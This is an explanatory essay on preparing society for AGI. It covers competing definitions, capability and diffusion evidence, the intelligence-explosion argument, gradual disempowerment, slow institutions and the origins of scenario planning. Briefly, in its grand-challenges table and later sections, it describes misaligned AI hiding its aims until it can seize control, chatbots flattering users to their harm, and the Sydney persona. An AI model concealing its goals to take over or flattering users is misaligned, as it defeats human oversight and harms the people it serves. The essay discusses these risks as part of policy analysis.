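# Planning the social introduction of AGI: why building it is not enough and what preparation can achieve

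## What it means to introduce AGI into society

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, from bookkeeping to medical diagnosis to scientific research. Several companies have made building one their stated goal. Introducing AGI into society is a separate task, which requires deciding who may use it and when, which decisions people hand over to it, who is responsible for its mistakes, and how people whose work it takes over will earn a living. The *transition* is the period in which AGI arrives and the economy, government and daily life adjust to it. *Transition planning* is the work people do before or during that period to shape how AGI enters society.

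Introducing AGI into society also differs from *alignment*, the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A well-aligned system could still be deployed in a country that has no law on liability for its errors.

### Where AGI begins, and where superintelligence does

People have defined AGI in many ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, begins the history in its briefing *AGI* with Mark Gubrud. Writing about international security in 1997, he meant machines that could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. According to the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002 to distinguish their ambition from "narrow" AI, meaning programs that each do one thing, such as filtering spam. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans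 at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a series of levels, which Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* A "competent" AGI outperforms the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" one outperforms nine in ten skilled humans, and a superintelligent one outperforms them all.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure progress towards AGI with a single score. It takes ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weights each at 10%, and sets 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but their results still show that a system can do well on general knowledge and score zero on storing new long-term memories. The researchers add that the score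 does not directly predict automation or economic spread.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) sort definitions of AGI by what they assess. Some assess a system's impact on the world, which nobody can test in a laboratory because it depends on what firms and legislators do with the system. Others assess its inner workings, which are hard to observe. Most assess its behaviour on benchmarks, where developers can raise scores without making anything useful. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) takes this as a sign that the concept is contested, not merely new.

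The argument became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected the objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

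Others date AGI's arrival earlier. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that human-level machine intelligence was already here by any reasonable criterion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models. He argues, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were barely articulate, yet people could ask them for almost anything.

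Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, argues that AGI was always a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which did no harm while it was still distant. But AI capabilities turned out to be jagged, superhuman in some respects and poor in others, so today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. A plan that begins "when AGI arrives" therefore has no agreed starting signal. Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have drawn that lesson in April 2026, when, according to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, they replaced the AGI clause in their contract with a fixed date in 2032. Toner wants people to name the particular milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research, or AI as adaptable as a human worker.

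*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, at nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The comparison limits the experts to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence first. The report uses AGI to mean AI that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and places AGI and superintelligence on one continuum with no sharp border between them.

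### What AI can do in December 2026

Whether or not current systems count as AGI, they are strong enough that much of this planning concerns the present. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). In November it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Among the more practical feats that Genewein and colleagues list, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier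 of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, where the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between moves. Performance is still uneven across tasks. AGI Society lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

### Why arrival may be a series of steps

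Genewein and colleagues think AGI is more likely to bring a series of large changes than to arrive on a single day, as popular accounts suggest. Part of their argument doesn't depend on new breakthroughs. Each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed task by a factor of about three. Together these make the same AI workload at least four times cheaper every year. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only the largest companies can now afford would come within reach of small firms and then of individuals. Each step would have its own consequences, and any new capabilities would add to them. These projections assume that the trends of the past decade continue, which the researchers treat as uncertain.

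Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that AGI will arrive on a single day, but they expect a much slower change, with economic effects taking decades, as they did with electricity and computing. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) maintained that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made an exception to the wider theory for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The two camps therefore differ mainly over pace, which matters greatly to planners because a legislature that can adapt over twenty years may be unable to do so in two. If either camp is right, planning for a single arrival day is the wrong approach. Some developers go further and argue for releasing systems gradually, so that people can learn between steps.

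### From laboratory to institutions

Part of the confusion about AGI's arrival comes from treating events that can be years apart as one. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use, which usually lags its invention. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between new methods, the products that companies build on them, and people's decisions to use those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title, based on the same work, describe four stages, with a separate measure for each and the factors that slow it.

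| Stage | What happens | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do something in the laboratory | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product | A company turns the model into something people can use | Studies of how much it helps users | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Adoption | People and organisations start using it | Surveys | Learning time, safety concerns |
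| Adjustment | Firms reorganise; laws and norms change | Economic indicators | The pace of organisations, legislatures and professions |

Results at one stage are weak evidence about the next. Passing the bar exam shows that a model has a capability, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. The public may also be unaware of capabilities that are not available in products. OpenAI, for example, produced its work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which it was selling at the time.

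Software offers the best current measurement of the whole chain, because programmers leave a record at every step. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing platform, from 2022 to 2026. The economists matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI undetected. With the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, the bundles of changes programmers record as they go, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the economists found more new apps but no increase in total use.

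Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide to ship it. They put the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next step, which is low. The standard formula shows how hard such a limit binds. Give AI-written code X and human effort H equal weight, purely as an illustration, and output is

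Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%, because H stays at 1.

The study excludes software that companies write for internal use and measures quality only indirectly. It also cannot establish whether the new apps go unused because they are poor or because users need time to find them. Programming is the most advanced use of generative AI, so the figures may not apply to other fields. The gap between 180% and 30% describes tools available up to the spring of 2026, and the bottleneck may not be permanent. Better models could produce code that needs less review, or take over the reviewing.

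AI is less present in everyday life further from the software industry. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) wrote in September that he could easily have spent his recent weeks away from work without thinking about AI at all. He called it a rounding error in everyday life.

### What transition planning covers and who does it

Planners have a handful of tools for the later stages. They write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how events could unfold, not predictions. They also run exercises in which officials or executives rehearse a crisis. Economists model how AGI could affect wages and growth, and policy staff draft measures that a government could adopt quickly if the economists prove right. Two more tools belong mostly to *frontier developers*, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models of their time. These developers can decide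 who gets a system and when, and they can make agreements with competitors about safety and speed.

No single body is in charge of introducing AGI into society. Developers control release and know most about what is coming, but they also have products to sell. Governments can tax, legislate and compel, but they usually act later. Research institutes work between the two. At RAND, an American policy research organisation, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a given risk materialises. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding across its projects, that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins. Futurists, who study long-range possibilities for a living or out of conviction, started before any of these groups.

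### From futurist workshops to government reports

The first conference on AGI, AGI-08, ended with a workshop on the subject's social, ethical and "futurological" implications in 2008. The organisers complained that earlier discussions had not always taken the technical work into account, and they wanted to correct this. The programme was still an odd mixture, with Steve Omohundro speaking on "The Basic AI Drives", Hugo de Garis on "The Artilect War" and J. Storrs Hall on "Engineering Utopia". A year later the questions had become more practical. The programme for AGI-09's workshop *The Future of AI*, in Arlington, Virginia, included "The Economics of AI" by the economist Robin Hanson and a talk by James Albus on how people would get income if AGI did all the jobs. The call for papers said that self-driving cars could save tens of thousands of lives, but that they would be illegal to operate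 and liability law would make them prohibitive to manufacture. The organisers were describing a gap between what a technology can do and how far institutions have adjusted to it, at a time when self-driving cars barely existed. AGI-15's *Workshop on Socioeconomic Implications* continued the theme in 2015, with a retired sociologist, Ted Goertzel, as keynote speaker and a panel on life, society and economy under advanced AGI.

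Early discussions of AGI involved few people, and they had little influence over budgets. The discussion spread as the technology advanced. OpenAI wrote a definition of AGI into its charter in 2018. Legg, who had helped to popularise the word, co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote its 2026 report, which calls for preparation across many disciplines and countries. Governments also became involved. In January 2025 Britain's science ministry and its AI Safety Institute published the *International AI Safety Report*, which METR draws on to describe AGI's risks. Members of the public have joined the discussion far less. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 2026 report from Stanford's planned hundred-year study of AI concluded that they have had little say.

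## Why a system that works is not enough

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI will force people to make many hard decisions in a short time, some of them before any superintelligence can help. They reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, that the outcome depends entirely on alignment. Many people who expect superintelligence hold this view. They think that people will lose control permanently if developers fail to align it, and that if developers succeed, the aligned system can solve the remaining problems. Other researchers think that people could lose control of their economies and governments even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Both arguments assume that institutions act more slowly than the technology changes.

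### A century of change in ten years

If every discovery, war and political movement of the years 1925 to 2025 had happened before the end of 1935, the first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote of the actual crisis that a decision made within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. The faster pace matters because people can't speed up along with their technology. To show this, MacAskill and Moorhouse also picture the century running at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

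Their argument that something like this could happen starts with research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing used to train the largest AI models was growing 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms added a further threefold gain each year, and improvements made after training added roughly another factor of three. Once AI can do research as well as people, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to AI's than to humanity's.

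To turn effort into progress they use a formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4, which makes each advance harder than the last, since people find the easy ideas first. When S grows at a steady rate, technology grows at λ/β times that rate, so 4% more researchers a year gives 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25%. Fitting a century of this growth into ten years takes at least a 600-fold rise in research effort, roughly a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own development. Effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten millionfold over the decade, which is enough for more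 than 300 years of progress.

That margin can absorb a lot of error. Experiments take time and laboratories need equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse allow another factor of ten for physical limits, and they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. But the margin depends on how progress is assumed to rise with research effort. In a footnote, they credit Phil Trammell with a version of the formula in which extra researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. The same ten-millionfold increase in effort gives growth of 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that this is close enough to leave the case unclear, especially once the formula again accounts for new ideas getting harder to find.

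They also expected the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and particle physics. The proofs that AI produced in the autumn of 2026 fit that expectation, but it is unclear whether they signal faster progress in general. In a 2026 note on a chart of automation levels published by the AI company Anthropic, Narayanan warned against assuming that automated tasks mean automated processes, that automated processes mean faster progress, and that faster progress means an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that individual researchers have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all consult the same few models will tend to have the same ideas.

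In terms of the formula, he expects a low λ for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect the opposite. They cite work suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average ability as the profession grows, and copies of an AI model do not get worse as their number rises. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about the value of one exponent, which economists have so far had to estimate from human research.

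### Which problems can wait for superintelligence

A century of progress would also bring many problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the largest ones *grand challenges*. A development qualifies if how it is handled changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between human extinction and an ideal civilisation. Few of these challenges are about AI itself, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines.

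An obvious objection to starting on such a list today is that an aligned superintelligence will plan better than any committee, so people should get alignment right and leave the remaining problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for many problems. Searching for new drugs by hand today gains only the few years before AI does it faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later for the same reason. For everything else, they see reason to start early if the problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the chance to deal with it will disappear before then.

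| Grand challenge | Example | Why it cannot simply wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems hide their aims until they can seize control | Arrives early |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones | Arrives early |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI argues fluently for any claim, true or false | Arrives early |
| Concentration of power | An automated army never refuses its leader's orders | Arrives early, and the chance to prevent it closes early |
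| Competitive pressure | Countries that cut corners on safety grow faster | The chance closes early |
| Locked-in values | A regime replaces its officials with copies of one loyal AI | The chance closes early |
| Digital minds | Companies create vast numbers of AIs that may be conscious | The chance closes early |
| Space resources | The first country to mine asteroids outgrows all the others | The chance closes early |

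The list also includes abundance, where the challenge is to ensure that great new wealth reaches most people, and "unknown unknowns", which nobody can prepare for specifically.

Their clearest example of a problem that could arrive before superintelligence is people seizing power. The leader of a government or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to entrench himself. He would then control the superintelligence that came later, and no one else could use it to restore the balance of power.

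Some opportunities to prepare have deadlines. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten the process much. The people in office when it arrives will probably have been there for some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, so a clause that diplomats add now could still apply when companies are mining asteroids.

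Another opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it builds superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Suppose, as an illustration, that a country values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. A guaranteed fifth of everything is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2. Both countries therefore gain by signing an agreement now, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Neither country can easily guarantee that it will keep its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging.

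Early decisions also affect how well people can use a superintelligence. In 2025, British and American civil servants who handled sensitive material could not easily use publicly available models. A government that has not sorted out its procurement and confidentiality rules will get good advice late, and a leader who picks advisers for their loyalty may ignore it anyway. Developers also have to decide what an aligned system should do when its instructions conflict. For example, if it must obey both the US Constitution and the president, they have to decide how sure it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Aligning the system more closely does not settle this, because someone still has to choose what to align it with.

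This case against leaving the problems to AI is weaker the sooner AI that could help solve a problem arrives after the problem itself. If capability comes in steps, AI good enough to help draft a treaty may appear well before AI that can overturn a government, and waiting would then do less harm than MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. They want people to widen that lead by building forecasting, fact-checking and negotiating tools early. Even then, better advice would not shorten fixed delays such as the wait for an election.

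### Losing influence while every system behaves

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not assume sudden AI progress, and in its scenario no AI system rebels or disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well today for two reasons: people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need people in order to work. They think the second reason matters more and is easily overlooked because these systems have always needed people.

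Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and pay for human labour has made up about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies grow, ship and roast coffee for ordinary people because those people have money, which they have mainly because companies need their work. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to one that lets AI decide, so even reluctant managers will have to hand decisions over. Even the expectation of this change can speed it up, since neither workers nor employers will pay for years of training for a job that may soon disappear.

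Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded government with today's *rentier states*, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources. Because these states need little from their citizens, their citizens have less influence over them. With automated police and surveillance, a government would also have less reason to fear revolt.

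Harmful cultural ideas have always had a natural limit, because a movement that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it. AI systems that create and spread ideas would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes responded as a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in models from other companies, and Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it so easily.

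Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check only moves the problem. If voters taxed the AI companies and shared out the proceeds, citizens would have an income again, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Either outcome is possible even if every AI system is aligned. A company's AI can cut costs and a ministry's AI can raise revenue, both as instructed, while society as a whole moves away from what people want.

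The labour share is evidence both for and against this argument. It shows how central human work is to the economy, but it also stayed steady through a century of automation. The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all cognitive work, which AGI by definition could do. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but many of them had no established democracy to lose, so they are weak evidence of how a country with old and well-defended voting rights would behave. Pensioners already live on other people's output and vote in large numbers, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to protect them.

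*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that these accounts all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. People might well interrupt it. Opposition to data centres has already grown, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, interprets it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) largely as an outlet for wider economic fears. People who are losing wages but can still vote could stop the construction long before they lost the ability to do so.

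Researchers also disagree about whether competition must weaken people's protections. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, convened a workshop on the question in July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes used historical episodes to argue that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell responded with a model in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. If that holds up, planners should care about the number of competitors.

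In Duvenaud's view, there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". *Gradual Disempowerment* offers no complete remedy, but it proposes ways to measure disempowerment, such as tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, or the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Statisticians could start on these measures now, and a government with the figures would at least know whether the process was under way.

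### Slow institutions and slow diffusion

Institutions can be slow even when everyone wants them to hurry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that one reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice. In ordinary times a drug takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulator. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thinks AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt his forecasts, also complain that institutions are slow. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the last century.

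MacAskill and Moorhouse think slow institutions will react too late. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, instead expect that slowness to delay the technology's spread, because hospitals, courts and companies will adopt AI at their own pace. In their view, society would have decades to adjust and would not need an emergency plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that both benefits and harms appear when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, which leaves many points at which people can intervene. They warn against confusing availability with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion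 on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

These figures are old, and the first has since changed. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI introduced a feature that chose the right model automatically. A badly designed menu was therefore partly responsible for the slow uptake that had seemed to come from human habit. Product changes can remove some obstacles to diffusion very quickly, but others, such as licensing law, require political action.

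*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that anything about later effects can be inferred from this. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, clarifies the disagreement by breaking the expectation of imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. A reader who accepts all three directions but doubts the speeds would want the same preparations with a later deadline.

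The diffusion argument is most vulnerable on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove external obstacles by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. Narayanan went a little further in his 2026 note, writing that people stay in control because they are needed at many points in a process, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break that. He considers the loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing a developer uses.

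Even without self-improvement, slow adoption protects society only from harms that arise when the slow adopters themselves use AI. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers does not have to wait for the hospital to retrain its staff. Amodei took Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that this danger had arrived, because it showed how much frontier models could do in cyberattacks. In such cases slow adoption is a weakness, because attackers start using AI before defenders do.

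The best-known argument against emergency planning now includes a planning agenda. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November and wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace, but they now want serious institutional reform and a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected of these defences. In their example from medicine, if AI finds drugs faster than regulators can test them, identifying the bottleneck is not enough, and someone has to work out how to test drugs faster and safely. They also test whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of self-improvement. In the first round, expert reviewers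 rejected the papers AI agents had written, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, and tasks without them.

### If alignment fails, does anything else matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think people are discussing the transition in the wrong order. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, leaving nobody to benefit from a scheme for sharing the gains from AI.

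MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that takeover by AI is a serious danger, and they consider it more neglected than it should be. They cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, just over half of whom gave a probability of at least 10% to uncontrolled AI causing extinction or something comparably bad. But someone who puts that probability at 10% also thinks there is a 90% chance that other things will decide how well the future goes. A takeover by people is also likely to become possible before a takeover by AI alone, because it is easier for AI to overthrow a government with the help of people who already hold power than without it.

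Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Governments would have to negotiate the halt, check that nobody cheats, and enforce it. This is the kind of institutional work that transition planners do, and engineering cannot replace it. Less drastic proposals for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, also need agreements. The alignment-first objection is a reason not to work on wages while neglecting control, but it does not show that control is purely technical.

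Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and that this does not seem particularly hard. If they are right, technical success is close to assured and the remaining difficulty is social. Technical success is close to impossible if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and almost nothing else then matters.

### Plans made in ignorance

Someone who thinks the transition matters might still doubt that it can be planned. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published an essay on how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society mostly got even the direction wrong, as he has conceded. Transition plans depend on predicting those social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that most observers did not foresee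 the spread of AI companions or the mental harm that flattering chatbots did to some users.

Bad predictions can lead to bad laws. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or which tests would detect it. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real danger, so Anthropic backed disclosure rules first and only later called for binding ones. He connects this with the *Collingridge dilemma*, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma is as much an argument against waiting as it is against legislating early.

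Drastic measures carry the greatest risk. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, whose main dangers are familiar ones such as inequality. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends new work in law, a legal scholar points out that this argument does not apply to laws against existing harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

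MacAskill and Moorhouse favor measures that would help in many futures and have few downsides if the intelligence explosion never comes. One such measure is the *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a precaution only if a test reveals some dangerous ability. Until then, it requires little beyond the testing. They compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke.

Some of their other suggestions are riskier. One is to start the intelligence explosion earlier by speeding up research on algorithms now, so that less room remains for a sudden jump later. If they have misjudged the later jump, the world just gets dangerous AI sooner. They also note that merging all AGI development into one project would ease the race in which developers give up caution for fear of a rival, but would put enormous power in a few hands. Not knowing what will happen is a good reason to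 reject plans that work only if a particular forecast comes true, but a weak reason to reject training civil servants or collecting better statistics.

### Is the transition as important as the technology?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome needs both technical success, with a probability of 0.8, and a successful transition, with a probability of 0.5. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Adding ten percentage points to the transition raises it to 0.48, while adding ten to the technical side raises it only to 0.45. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, the same increase helps more when it goes to the lower one. With different starting figures, that could be the technical side.

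| Illustrative assumption | Starting value | Ten points more on technical success | Ten points more on the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical success 0.8, transition 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Technical success very unlikely: 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.03 |
| Institutions adapt well: 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| As in the first row, but a failed transition keeps half the value of a good one | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.64 |

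The second row is roughly the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. With odds that poor, technical work is worth ten times as much as work on the transition. The third row is closer to what someone who trusted ordinary adaptation would expect, and in that case the choice between the two kinds of work hardly matters.

The calculation leaves out cost. In the first row, ten points on the transition gain 0.08 and ten on the technical side gain 0.05, so the transition is the better use of money only if its ten points cost less than 1.6 times as much. The technical improvement might be harder, since moving from 0.8 to 0.9 halves the remaining chance of failure, while moving the transition from 0.5 to 0.6 removes only a fifth of its chance of failure. On the other hand, a laboratory can test a new alignment technique, but nobody can run a society's transition twice to find out what helped.

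The two factors also affect each other. The 0.5 is the chance of a successful transition *given* that the system works. If an agreement between developers adds ten points to that chance and gives engineers time to gain five on the technical side, the result is 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51. But technical progress can also make the transition harder. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies and ministries hand decisions to AI more readily as it becomes more reliable. If gaining ten points of technical success lowers the chance of a successful transition by six, the overall chance becomes 0.90 × 0.44, a little under 0.40, and the better system leaves people slightly worse off. People who would leave the planning to the AI are counting on a third case, in which aligned AI gives good advice and people take it. Both factors then rise together, to 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 if each gains ten points.

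Allowing for partial success changes the answer most. The product counts every failed transition as a total loss, but a country that handles AGI badly may still end up with better medicine and some years of avoidable unemployment. In the last row of the table, a failed transition keeps half the value of a good one, and technical work comes out ahead. With the original probabilities, and if technical failure is worth nothing, this happens once a failed transition keeps more than about 23% of the value. But technical failure may also keep some value, since some faulty systems can be withdrawn. If it too kept half, adding ten percentage points to the chance of technical success would gain 0.025, while adding ten to the chance of a good transition would gain 0.04, so transition work would come out ahead again. The claim that the transition matters as much as the technology is therefore strongest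 for failures that people cannot undo, such as a permanent seizure of power, and weakest for those that a later government could repair.

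## How transition scenarios are written and what they are for

Planners have to think about permanent failures before they happen, but nobody can reliably predict how AGI will affect society. Scenarios are one of the oldest ways around this problem. A scenario is useful if it changes how people think about their own decisions, even if events turn out differently. Herman Kahn, an American strategist who worked at RAND early in the Cold War, wrote imagined sequences of events to make officials think through a nuclear war step by step. His approach later interested planners at the French branch of the oil company Shell, including Pierre Wack, who went on to lead scenario work for the whole company. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) described how he and his colleagues learned, mostly by failing, what it takes to change a manager's mind.

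### How Shell's planners reached its managers

In the late 1960s Shell's planning system covered everything from the oil well to the petrol station. Its plans ran six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack did not think better forecasters would help. He wrote that forecasts are often right, so companies come to rely on them, but the forecasts then miss the big shifts that make a whole strategy obsolete.

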